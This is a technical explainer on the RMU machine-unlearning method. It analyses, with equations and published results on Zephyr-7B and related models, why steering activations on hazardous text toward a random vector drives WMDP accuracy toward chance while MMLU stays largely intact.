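# Why steering activations toward random directions degrades a language model's answers on hazardous questions

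## What does the method do to a model, and what happens to its answers?

Machine unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained machine-learning model. It began as a response to privacy law, because people may ask a company to delete their data and the company would rather not retrain its model from scratch. With large language models, unlearning also aims to remove knowledge of pathogens or computer break-ins that a model could give an attacker, while leaving everything else alone.

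Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a well-known method for doing this. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which still uses RMU as the baseline, reports a technique that lowers accuracy on hazardous questions further on two small open models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

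RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations on hazardous text move toward a random vector that has nothing to do with biology or hacking. Afterwards, the model does little better than guessing on questions about those subjects. It isn't obvious why this happens, since the training data contain no wrong answers or refusals for the model to imitate.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023 and the usual test case for RMU, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. The MLP's input matrices determine how strongly each of several thousand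 neurons fires, and its output matrix determines what vector each firing neuron contributes. Both parts add their results to the token's existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

Write $h^{(l)}(t)$ for the activation of token $t$ as it leaves layer $l$, and $g^{(l:k)}$ for everything the model computes between that point and the output of a later layer $k$. Then

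$$h^{(k)} = g^{(l:k)}\big(h^{(l)}\big).$$

Strictly, $g^{(l:k)}$ takes in the activations of all the tokens so far, since attention mixes them. After the last layer, $N$, the unembedding matrix $W$ turns the final token's activation into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$:

$$z = W h^{(N)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

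Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same factor, so no probability changes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A model's highest logit can therefore fall without its probabilities becoming nearly equal, although it is easy to describe both as the model being "uncertain".

### The loss

RMU needs two sets of text: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers that the benchmark's question writers had worked from. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for passages on offensive techniques, had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored 9 or more. For the retain set, they chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered retain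 texts on general biology and general computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set differed greatly in content from the forget set, because training on similar texts tended to restore the removed knowledge. RMU does not train on the benchmark's questions.

There are two copies of the model, one frozen and one whose weights change. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\| h^{(l)}_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \big\|^2\right].$$

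Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set, $n_f$ is its number of tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages. The double bars denote the norm, or Euclidean length, of a vector. The direction $u$ is a random vector of length 1, drawn once before training and then kept fixed. The experimenter chooses the coefficient $c$, so the target vector $c\,u$ has length $c$. The loss compares activations with this target at layer $l$, the edited layer. It is zero when every token of every hazardous passage has the activation $c\,u$ at that layer.

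The retain loss has the same shape, with the frozen copy in the place of the random target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\| h^{(l)}_{\text{updated}}(t) - h^{(l)}_{\text{frozen}}(t) \big\|^2\right].$$

Now $x_r$ is a passage of $n_r$ tokens from the retain set. Training minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

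where the retain weight $\alpha$ sets the price of disturbing harmless text.

The most detailed theoretical study of the method uses a slightly different formula. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write $h^{(l)}$ for the average over all the tokens of a passage, where Li and colleagues compare token by token. With $\bar h$ for that average, the two versions differ by a spread term:

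$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big\|h(t) - c\,u\big\|^2 = \big\|\bar h - c\,u\big\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big\|h(t) - \bar h\big\|^2.$$

A loss on the average alone could reach zero with the tokens scattered widely around $c\,u$, as long as the scatter balanced out. The token-by-token loss also penalises the scatter, so it pushes every forget-set token toward $c\,u$. Dang and colleagues' mathematics assumes that every one of these tokens lands close to that point.

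### One training step

The usual settings for Zephyr-7B are to edit layer 7 with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps in batches of four passages.

A training step starts with a batch of biology passages, each cut at 512 tokens. The updated copy processes them up to layer 7. At every token, the training program subtracts $c\,u$ from the activation and squares the length of the result. The average of these squares is the forget loss. The program then runs a batch of Wikitext through both copies, computes the mean squared distance between their layer 7 activations, multiplies it by 1,200 and adds it to the forget loss. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each trainable weight would affect this total, and the optimiser (AdamW, a variant of gradient descent) adjusts each weight slightly to lower it. The trainable weights are all in layers 5, 6 and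 7. Li and colleagues alternate between subjects, so the next step uses cybersecurity text.

At the first step the two copies are identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are zero and the first update follows the forget loss alone. From the second step on, the heavily weighted retain loss also affects the updates. A forget-set activation of negligible length would give a forget loss of about $6.5^2 \approx 42$. If every Wikitext activation drifted by a distance of only 0.1, the weighted retain loss would already be $1200 \times 0.01 = 12$. The total loss is therefore lowest when the model changes in a way that strongly affects its activations on hazardous text and barely affects them on other text.

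The training directly controls only the output of layer 7. Its calculation does not involve layers 8 to 31, the logits, or answers to any questions. The answers degrade as a side effect of how the later layers, which training leaves unchanged, process that output.

### No vector at run time

RMU changes a language model's weights during training, whereas some other methods add a vector to the model's activations while it runs. When training ends, the experimenter can discard the frozen copy, the number $c$ and the vector $u$, leaving an ordinary model of the same size and shape with different weights in three layers. The new weights produce an activation close to $c\,u$ for a passage on virology, and roughly the original activation for an article about a football club. The model has no separate filter for hazardous text, so the same few matrices have to both distinguish it from harmless text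 and disturb the activations.

Li and colleagues state that they restricted unlearning to the MLPs because these encode a model's knowledge. *Unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a research note from a summer 2024 training program for alignment researchers, reports that the published implementation changes only the output matrix of each MLP. If so, the neurons of layer 5 fire on any given text exactly as they did before, because their inputs and input matrices are unchanged, and only the vectors they write into the residual stream are new. Firing can also change in layers 6 and 7, because their input includes layer 5's altered output. The note suggests that training may redirect the output of neurons that fire on hazardous text toward the random direction, in which case the model would also lose whatever those neurons used to contribute. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

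According to the note, the method uses one random direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. In the code, "layer 7" means the output of layer 7, which is also the input of layer 8, so some descriptions place the edit at layer 8.

### The tests and the scores

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are a proxy because they test knowledge closely related to truly dangerous information, not the information itself. MMLU, an older benchmark covering 57 subjects from law to college mathematics, is used to measure the knowledge the model should keep. Both benchmarks offer four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%. The scoring program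 takes the letter with the highest logit after the question, out of A, B, C and D, as the model's answer.

On Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues found that RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP-Biology from 63.7% to 28.8% and on WMDP-Cyber from 43.5% to 28.8%, while MMLU slipped from 58.1% to 56.8%. Measured against the 25% floor, the model lost about 90% of its advantage over guessing in biology, about 80% in cybersecurity, and 4% on MMLU. Those are the numbers that an explanation has to account for, and they are not peculiar to one group or one model:

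| Model and source | Edited layer | $c$ | $\alpha$ | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 28.8 | 43.5 → 28.8 | 58.1 → 56.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, Li and colleagues | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Li and colleagues | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

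The two Zephyr-7B rows come from separate training runs. Li and colleagues chose among 150, 300 and 500 steps, while Dang and colleagues used 500, so a gap of two or three points is unsurprising. The large changes in the coefficient needed from model to model are more striking. All of these are open models from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the figures are not direct evidence about frontier systems.

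A score of 28.8% is slightly above chance. A model that guessed blindly would score within about 2.4 points of 25% on 1,273 questions 95% of the time, and within about 1.9 points on the larger cybersecurity set. Both of Dang and colleagues' scores fall outside these ranges. The model may still be using a little knowledge, or it may have come to favour a letter that happens to be correct more than a quarter of the time, but accuracy alone can't show which.

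The damage follows the subject of the training text fairly closely. Li and colleagues did not train on chemistry, and Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after RMU. The loss also extends beyond the public questions. On 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, accuracy before and after RMU was similar to accuracy on the public set. Other unlearning methods of the time did not confine the damage in this way. One of them, SSD, weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It left Zephyr-7B at 50.2% on WMDP-Biology but still lowered its MMLU score to 40.7%. General damage to the model would produce a pattern like SSD's, so an account of RMU has to explain why its damage stays mostly confined to the subject of the training text.

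A score near 25% shows that the order of the four answer letters' logits no longer depends on which answer is correct, but it is weak evidence about why. The four letters could be almost tied, the model could strongly prefer the same letter every time, or the whole output could have broken down, leaving the four letters as unlikely tokens among many thousands. The breakdown is obvious when the model writes freely, because it tends to produce fragments rather than fluent wrong answers.

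Researchers have proposed three accounts of what goes wrong between layer 7 and the answer. Li and colleagues propose the norm account, in which activations on hazardous text grow so long that the later layers can no longer process them. In the confidence account, which Dang and colleagues derive mathematically, an activation close to a random vector leads to logits that are partly random and have a lower peak, and the model then emits wrong or meaningless tokens. The propagation account starts from the same group's measurements of noise sensitivity, which is how much a later layer's output changes when noise enters at an earlier one. According to this account, the harm depends on how the disturbance spreads from the edited layer through the layers above it.

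## How can one large vector overwhelm the layers that follow?

Li and colleagues explained their method in one sentence, writing that lengthening a model's activations on hazardous text at an early layer "makes it difficult for later layers to process the activations". They said their experiments suggested this, but they did not describe a mechanism.

An earlier version of the method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), moved activations on hazardous text in a direction chosen to make the model resemble a novice in the subject. After removing parts of CUT one at a time, Li and colleagues concluded that it worked because it increased the norm (length) of the activations, not because of their direction. They replaced the chosen direction with a random one, kept the same norm, and found that the method performed as well as before. Their paper doesn't report the figures behind this conclusion.

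They also plotted activation norms while they trained Yi-34B. After about 200 steps, the norms on the forget set rose sharply. On general biology and computing texts, which the training loss did not use, the norms stayed close to those of the frozen model. The plot confirms that the training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence about why the answers fail. The target vector for Yi-34B had a length of 300, so the activations had to grow for the loss to fall, whether or not their length does any damage. The activations also changed direction as they grew, so separating the two effects requires tests that vary length and direction independently.

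### What a later layer receives

The claim is odd when set beside the architecture, because these models rescale the residual stream before every attention block and every MLP. Zephyr-7B and its base model, Mistral-7B, use root-mean-square normalisation, or RMSNorm. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

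The gains $\gamma_i$ are learned numbers that RMU doesn't change, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without them the result is $\sqrt{d}\,x/\|x\|$, which points the same way as $x$ and always has length $\sqrt{d}$. In Zephyr-7B, where activations have 4,096 entries, that length is 64. An activation of norm 2 and one of norm 200 therefore give the next sublayer the same input if they point the same way. Normalisation doesn't change the length of the stream itself, because the sublayer works on a normalised copy and adds its output to the original.

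So no attention block or MLP receives a vector that is too long. A large vector can only do harm indirectly, by taking up a greater share of each block's input.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's activation for some token has norm 2 at the end of layer 7. Call this vector the content, since it holds everything the model has worked out so far about the token and its context. Training then adds a vector of norm 6.5 at right angles to the content. The sum has norm $\sqrt{2^2 + 6.5^2} = 6.80$, so normalisation now divides by 6.80 instead of 2. The content's norm after normalisation therefore falls from 1 to $2/6.80 = 0.29$.

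A neuron in the next MLP computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The part of that sum that depends on the prompt shrinks to 29% of its former size. The added vector contributes the same amount to the sum for every hazardous prompt, and this amount may be large enough to keep the neuron on or off regardless of the question.

Attention is affected more, because it compares two normalised vectors. The score that determines how much one token draws on another is the product of a query, computed from the first token, and a key, computed from the second. If both tokens carry the added vector, the part of the score that depends on both contents is multiplied by 0.29 twice, which leaves about 0.086 of its old value. Suppose the name of a virus used to score 5 points higher than a neighbouring word. Softmax would give the name 148 times the weight of its neighbour. With the gap cut to 0.43, the name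 gets only 1.5 times the weight, and an attention head that used to pick it out now takes something closer to an average of the two words. The score also contains products of the added vector with each token's content, which can favour one word over another for reasons unrelated to the question.

Later updates also turn the stream less, even if a layer still computes the right one. A sublayer computes its output from the normalised copy, so the output does not get longer just because the stream has. An update of norm 0.5 at right angles to the stream turns it by 14 degrees when the stream has norm 2, but by only 4 degrees when the stream has norm 6.80.

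How severe all this is depends on how long the content was to begin with:

| Norm of the content | Norm after adding a vector of 6.5 | Content's share after normalisation | Relative size of an update of norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.58 | 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.08 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.07 |
| 4 | 7.63 | 0.52 | 0.13 → 0.07 |
| 6 | 8.85 | 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.06 |

"Overwhelm" would be too strong a word for the last row. Dang and colleagues found that norms in the early layers of Zephyr-7B start below 6.5, which is consistent with every row of the table.

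An informal post, *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, gives some support to the idea that an added vector's effect depends on its norm relative to the residual stream's. It reports that the residual stream's norm grows with depth in four model families, at a rate that differs between families, which may partly explain why the coefficient has to differ so much from model to model. With the added vector scaled to the average norm at each layer, all four models tested broke down at three times the calibrated strength. But that experiment is at most an analogy for RMU, because it added a vector related to safety behaviour to many layers at run time and measured safety, not knowledge.

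Activations normally grow with depth, which also limits how much the vector's size can explain. Dang and colleagues found that the original Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text already exceed the target vector's norm of 6.5 from about layer 11 upward, four layers after the edit. The vector can dominate what layers 8 and 9 receive, but it is unlikely to dominate what layer 31 receives unless the layers in between add much smaller updates than usual. Most of the lasting harm would therefore have to come from what the first few layers after the edit compute, or fail to compute, while the vector is still relatively large.

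### Replacement and flooding

The worked example showed flooding, where a large vector $c\,u$ is added to the original content $s$. The activation becomes $s + c\,u$, so $s is still present. In replacement, the activation becomes $c\,u$ and $s$ is lost. Descriptions of RMU can easily confuse the two, although they imply different things about what information is available to later layers.

Two recent papers describe RMU as replacing the original activations of forget-set text. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), these activations collapse toward a random vector $c\,u$. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates a complete collapse with a model that is supposed to forget that one parent was a florist and the other a game developer. If the activations of all the forget-set tokens reach $c\,u$, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to give the same response when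 asked about either parent's occupation, perhaps naming the same occupation or giving no answer.

If the activation at every token of every hazardous prompt were replaced with exactly the same vector, all those prompts would lead to the same logits. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If those vectors are identical, the average is that same vector whatever the weights are. The MLP then produces the same output at every token, and so does each later layer, up to the logits. The model would choose the same letter for every WMDP question, and its score would be the percentage of questions for which that letter is correct. In free writing, it would repeat a single token for as long as the replacement lasted.

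Flooding adds the same vector to every activation, so the differences between prompts are unchanged, since $(s_1 + c\,u) - (s_2 + c\,u) = s_1 - s_2$. Normalisation then brings the activations closer together. In the example, two contents that were at right angles end up 24 degrees apart. Neither step destroys information, and a layer trained on such inputs could learn to discount the constant part, but layers 8 to 31 have had no such training.

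The RMU loss is lowest when the random vector replaces the original activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant, RSV, whose loss favours flooding instead. Its target is the original activation plus a scaled random vector, so the loss is zero when all the original content is still there.

Replacing the activations is also more than forgetting requires. *Forget What Comes Next* proposes PINT, a method that penalises activations only for carrying information about the next token, and proves that RMU's loss is an upper bound on this penalty. Driving RMU's loss to zero would therefore remove that information. But activations could also vary from prompt to prompt, leaving RMU's loss large, without helping to predict the next token.

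However, training might not reach the minimum. In the example, the squared distance from the content to the target is $2^2 + 6.5^2 = 46.25$ before training. Adding $c\,u$ without changing the content reduces it to $2^2 = 4$. Flooding alone therefore removes 91% of the loss, leaving only 9% that erasing the content could remove.

Replacing the residual stream's content is also harder than overwhelming it with a large vector. Whatever the model has written there by the end of layer 4 passes through layers 5, 6 and 7 unchanged, and the MLPs in those layers can only add to it. They can overwhelm that content by adding one fixed vector whenever the text is hazardous, but to replace it they must also add its exact negative, which is different for every token in every passage. Training will probably find the fixed vector quickly and learn the cancellation only in part.

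Training cannot replace some tokens' activations with exactly $c\,u$. A language model processes text from left to right, so an opening "The" has the same activation whether the passage goes on to discuss smallpox or football. The forget loss pulls that activation toward $c\,u$, but the retain loss, which has a much heavier weight, holds it where it was.

Based on the loss and the architecture, we should expect the large vector mainly to overwhelm the later layers, with some of the original information also being erased. Whether this happens in a trained model has to be tested.

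### What the activations look like after training

At first sight, the measurements of Dang and colleagues seem to favour replacement. In the early layers of Zephyr-7B, the norm of activations on hazardous text climbs toward the coefficient during training. They also measured the cosine between those activations and $u$, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosines rose with the coefficient until most were close to 1.0. Dang's master's thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), which grew out of this work, lists the coefficients as 1, 2, 5 and 10. The cosines peak near 1.0 at coefficients of 5 and 10.

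But flooding predicts nearly the same result. If the content has norm 2 and stays intact at right angles to $u$, the cosine is $c/\sqrt{c^2 + 2^2}$, which gives 0.45, 0.71, 0.93 and 0.98 for the four coefficients. Exact replacement would give a cosine of 1 at every coefficient, including the smallest. The rise from low values is therefore evidence against replacement, at least for the weaker targets. Training may nevertheless erase more of the content when the target is larger.

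The measurements also average activations over the tokens of a passage, which tends to cancel differences between tokens. In an extreme case, 512 tokens could each have content of norm 2 in unrelated directions. The average content would have a norm of only 0.09, and with $c = 6.5$ the cosine of the averaged activation with $u$ would be above 0.999, although no token had lost any content. Real passages are less extreme because their tokens share a subject. Even so, a cosine of 1.0 for a passage's average gives little information about its individual tokens.

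The confidence account assumes replacement. Dang and colleagues treat whatever remains after subtracting $c\,u$ as small random noise unrelated to the earlier tokens. Under flooding, the remainder is the content itself, which depends on the prompt and, in the worked example, is nearly a third as long as the target vector.

In a 2024 research note on how shallow RMU is, Andy Arditi and a collaborator ran the original Zephyr-7B and the published RMU version on a handful of hazardous prompts and compared the activations at the last token of each. At the start of layer 8, which is the output of layer 7, the two models' activations diverged sharply in direction, and the norm in the RMU model jumped. Training changes layers 5, 6 and 7, so the position of the jump suggests that the MLP in layer 7 writes most of the added vector. The last token of a question is usually a question mark or formatting,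 so a jump there means that the model adds the vector in response to the context, not just to particular words such as "influenza".

Arditi interpreted this as flooding, in which the model adds a large random vector, or "junk", to the stream when the context is hazardous and otherwise does nothing. The jump alone can't establish that, since replacing the original activation with a large vector would also produce a long activation. The note reports a few days of informal work on a single pair of models. It also covers only the last token. If the vector wasn't added to some of the earlier tokens, attention in layer 8 and above could still draw on their content.

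The note's samples of generated text count against exact replacement. When asked about a drug-resistance mutation in influenza, the RMU model wrote "The", some line breaks, "The" again and then only line breaks. When asked about a processor feature and its effect on exploits, it produced a string of unrelated words and punctuation. That second output could not vary as it does if every token had the same activation. This is only a rough test, though, because the model may not treat its own gibberish as hazardous text, and training used a separate random direction for each subject.

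The content of a hazardous question may remain in the activations even though linear probes can barely predict the answer from them. Li and colleagues trained these probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer letter from the activations at a given layer, using half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. At every layer of the unlearned models, the probes did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. A linear probe can absorb a constant shift, so adding the same vector to every activation should not affect its accuracy. But the probes were trained to predict the answer, and the model may not have worked that out by layer 7. If the large vector stops layers 8 to 31 from working it out, a probe will find no answer at any layer,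 even if the content of the question is still there. A fairer test of whether the vector has replaced that content would measure how much the activations of different hazardous prompts still differ as they leave layer 7.

This evidence slightly favors the explanation that the large vector mainly overwhelms Zephyr-7B's later layers, with some loss of knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Some loss is still likely if training redirects neurons that used to carry knowledge.

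## Is it the length of the vector or its direction that does the damage?

Li and colleagues concluded that the vector's length does the damage and its direction hardly matters, but they published no numbers to support this. *Beyond Forgetting* allows a better test because it uses a target vector that represents a concept. If only length matters, steering toward a vector that represents truthfulness should degrade answers on hazardous questions as much as steering toward a random vector of the same length.

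### Adding a vector with a meaning

The training closely follows RMU. The edited layer is again layer 7, training lasts 500 steps, and only the MLP output matrices in layers 5 to 7 change. What differs is the target for hazardous text:

$$h^{(7)}_{\text{frozen}} + c\,v.$$

The vector $v$ has length 1 and is either random or a concept vector. Because the target includes the frozen model's activation, the loss trains the model to add a large component along $v$ to that activation rather than replace it.

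Dang and his co-authors derived a concept vector for truthfulness from half of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They ran the original model on true and false answers and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the two using the activations at layer 7. The truth vector is the regression's weights, rescaled to length 1. They derived a sentiment vector in the same way from positive and negative film reviews.

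The table gives accuracy in percent. WMDP refers to the biology and cybersecurity questions combined. The last two rows show a variant called ablation, which needs a separate explanation.

| Target for hazardous text | Zephyr-7B, WMDP | Zephyr-7B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, WMDP | Mistral-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Add a random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
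| Add the truth vector | 28.2 | 54.9 | 25.0 | 53.0 |
| "Ablate" a random vector | 50.2 | 57.7 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| "Ablate" the truth vector | 32.9 | 52.0 | 29.7 | 50.2 |

Adding either vector brings both models close to the 25% that guessing would give. The truth vector did slightly worse than the random one on Zephyr-7B and slightly better on Mistral-7B. Every other concept vector added to Zephyr-7B at layer 7 also brought accuracy close to 25%, including those for refusal, stereotyping, four languages and several kinds of instruction. Across 15 concept vectors, WMDP accuracy ended between 24.6% and 28.2%. Two of the 15 are exact opposites, for positive and negative sentiment, and they left the model at 26.5% and 24.6%, which would be hard to explain by anything special about either direction.

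This is good evidence for the norm account, but it is less decisive than it looks. The researchers searched for a suitable coefficient for each concept, so a direction that needed a longer vector got one. On Zephyr-7B, the chosen values run from 14 to 23. Also, once accuracy has reached the floor, a more damaging direction can't lower it further. A sharper test would compare scores with every direction set to the same modest length, enough to bring the model's accuracy about halfway down to guessing.

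Adding vectors also helps test whether RMU has to replace the original activations. In the same experiments, ordinary RMU left Zephyr-7B at 26.5% and Mistral-7B at 26.6%, so a target that keeps all the original content does at least as much harm as one that keeps none of it. The two methods weren't compared at equal strength, because the added vectors were more than twice as long as RMU's 6.5. The trained model also may not keep the original content even if its target does. Still, the results fit the view that flooding the activations is enough, without replacing them.

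Elsewhere in the paper, vectors of the same length had very different effects. At layer 30 of Zephyr-7B, with a coefficient of 2,600 for both vectors, the random vector lowered WMDP only to 47.9%, while the truth vector lowered it to 32.0%. MMLU stayed above 57% in both cases. At layer 15, the two WMDP scores had been nearly equal, at 29.9% and 30.1%. A likely reason is that a large random vector does its harm by disrupting later computations, and only one layer comes after layer 30. The truth vector may act more directly on the choice between the answer letters.

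The other exception is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. Random vectors lowered its WMDP score only from 64.4% to 58.8%. A vector derived from the instruction to think step by step lowered it to 42.6%, and one derived from prompts with five worked examples lowered it to 41.6%. These two concept vectors had coefficients of 50 and 60. If the random run used a similar coefficient, most of the drop came from direction rather than length. The concept vectors also did more general damage, lowering MMLU from 71.8% to 62.8% and 58.7%, while the random vector lowered it to 69.0%. So a long vector in any direction is enough to degrade the answers of Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B when the edit is early enough, but this may not hold much beyond those cases.

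### "Ablation" with a coefficient of 50

The ablation rows seem to contradict the norm account. If removing a particular component from the activations can lower the WMDP score to 32.9%, extra length can't be the cause. Removing a random component leaves the score at 50.2%, so the direction must matter a great deal.

The coefficient changes that reading. Write $a$ for the component of the original activation $h$ along $v$, that is, $a = h \cdot v$. The target is

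$$h - c\,a\,v.$$

With $c = 1$, the target is the original activation without its component along $v$, which is what ablation normally means. But the truth experiments used $c = 50$ for Zephyr-7B and $c = 60$ for Mistral-7B. On Zephyr-7B, training is supposed to change the component along $v$ from $a$ to $a - 50a = -49a$, which reverses it and makes it 49 times as large. On Mistral-7B, the factor is 59. This kind of ablation therefore also adds a vector parallel to $v$, with length $50|a|$ on Zephyr-7B.

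That length depends on how much of the activation lay along $v$. For a direction drawn uniformly at random in 4,096 dimensions, the typical component is $\|h\|/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64 of the activation's length. Multiplying by 50 gives a push of about 0.78 times the activation's length. The push in the addition experiment was 14, more than twice the length of a typical activation at layer 7, where Dang and colleagues found lengths below 6.5. Under the norm account, "ablating" a random vector with $c = 50$ should therefore have little effect, which matches the result.

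The truth vector's component may be larger. A push of 14 requires $a = 0.28$, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.14 with an activation of length 2, or 0.04 with one of length 6.5. The cosine for a random direction is about 0.016. A probe's weights come from the model's own activations, so this modest alignment would not be surprising.

If length is what counts, random ablation should start to work once the coefficient is large enough. On Zephyr-7B it does. The figures below assume that each random run used the coefficient of the concept run beside which the paper lists it:

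| Coefficient | Typical push relative to the activation's length (arithmetic) | WMDP after random ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 52.1 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 50.2 |
| 68 | 1.06 | 47.9 |
| 90 | 1.41 | 43.8 |
| 120 | 1.88 | 37.7 |

*Beyond Forgetting* argues instead that random ablation fails because a random vector is nearly at right angles to every concept, so ablating it removes nothing the model needs. That would explain failure at every coefficient, but not the steady decline in the table.

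Length alone can therefore explain the gap between 50.2% and 32.9%, if the truth component is large enough. But it doesn't explain why WMDP accuracy stayed at 49.1% under random ablation at layer 15, where a coefficient of 210 should push activations by about 3.3 times their length. Perhaps training never got close to such a distant target, or layers above 15 tolerate larger shifts.

The ablation runs also used a much lower retain weight than the addition runs, 20 instead of 1,200, which gave harmless text much weaker protection. "Ablating" the truth vector lowered MMLU scores by 6.4 points for Zephyr-7B and 9.4 for Mistral-7B, and some of its effect on WMDP may be part of this wider damage. Measuring the truth component, or rerunning the random condition with a push of equal length, would largely settle whether the vector's length or its direction does the damage.

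### Why the direction has to stay fixed

Length alone does not seem to cause the damage, because the damage nearly disappears when the program draws a new random direction at every training step. *Beyond Forgetting* tried this on Zephyr-7B with the addition loss. A fixed vector lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 26.5%, while a fresh vector at each step lowered it only to 53.1%. The fresh vectors also barely moved the activations. Their cosine with the original model's activations was 0.98, compared with 0.11 for the fixed vector.

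The explanation in the paper is that successive updates push in unrelated directions and undo each other. The squared loss makes this precise. Let $m$ be the average of all the vectors that the program might draw. Averaged over draws, the forget loss for an activation $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - h_{\text{frozen}} - c\,v\big\|^2 = \big\|h - h_{\text{frozen}} - c\,m\big\|^2 + c^2\big(1 - \|m\|^2\big).$$

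The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the best the model can do is shift its activations by $c\,m$. If the draws are spread evenly over all directions, the length-$c$ displacements targeted at each step cancel out on average. Then $m$ is zero, and the best response is to leave the activations unchanged.

RMU's own loss would give a different outcome, because its target is $c\,u$ without the original activation. Redrawing $u$ evenly over all directions would make the average target zero, so training would shrink activations on hazardous text instead of lengthening them.

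The test is therefore about training and provides little evidence about how later layers react to a long vector. A model has to learn a single response to hazardous text over hundreds of training steps, so it can only learn a displacement that is consistent across those steps. The addition experiments suggest that almost any direction would work early in the network.

The cosine of 0.11 also gives a rough check on the amount of flooding. If that run used a coefficient of 14 and the content stayed intact and perpendicular to the added vector, the content's length would be about 1.5. That is close to the invented value of 2 in the previous section's worked example, although the paper averages its activations over the tokens of a passage, which shortens them.

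### What "random" means in RMU

According to Dang and colleagues, RMU draws each entry of its random vector $u$ from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then rescales the vector to length 1. The vector is therefore not equally likely to point in every direction. Because no entry is negative, all such vectors lie in one small corner of the space, around the all-ones vector.

It is easy to work out how close together they are. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an average of 1/2, and its square has an average of 1/3. In $d$ dimensions, two independent draws $x$ and $y$ therefore have a dot product of about $d \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = d/4$, and each has a squared length of about $d/3$. Hence

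$$\cos(x, y) \approx \frac{d/4}{\sqrt{d/3}\,\sqrt{d/3}} = \frac34.$$

The all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$ has length $\sqrt d$, and its dot product with $x$ is about $d/2$, so

$$\cos(x, \mathbf{1}) \approx \frac{d/2}{\sqrt{d/3}\,\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\sqrt3}{2} \approx 0.87.$$

Both figures are calculated rather than measured. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine for a particular pair of draws will rarely differ from 0.75 by more than 0.01. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 changes neither cosine.

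RMU's target for Zephyr-7B has length 6.5. It combines a part of length 5.6 along the all-ones vector with a part of length 3.25 that differs from draw to draw. The larger part adds about 0.09 to every entry of the activation. RMSNorm does not remove this shift, but LayerNorm, the normalisation in some older models, would because it first subtracts the average of the entries. The same coefficient might therefore have less effect in those models.

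*Beyond Forgetting* contains a proof that a random vector is unlikely to line up with a concept by accident. For a concept vector $\lambda$ and a random $u$, both of length 1, the probability that $|u \cdot \lambda| \le \epsilon$ is at least

$$1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

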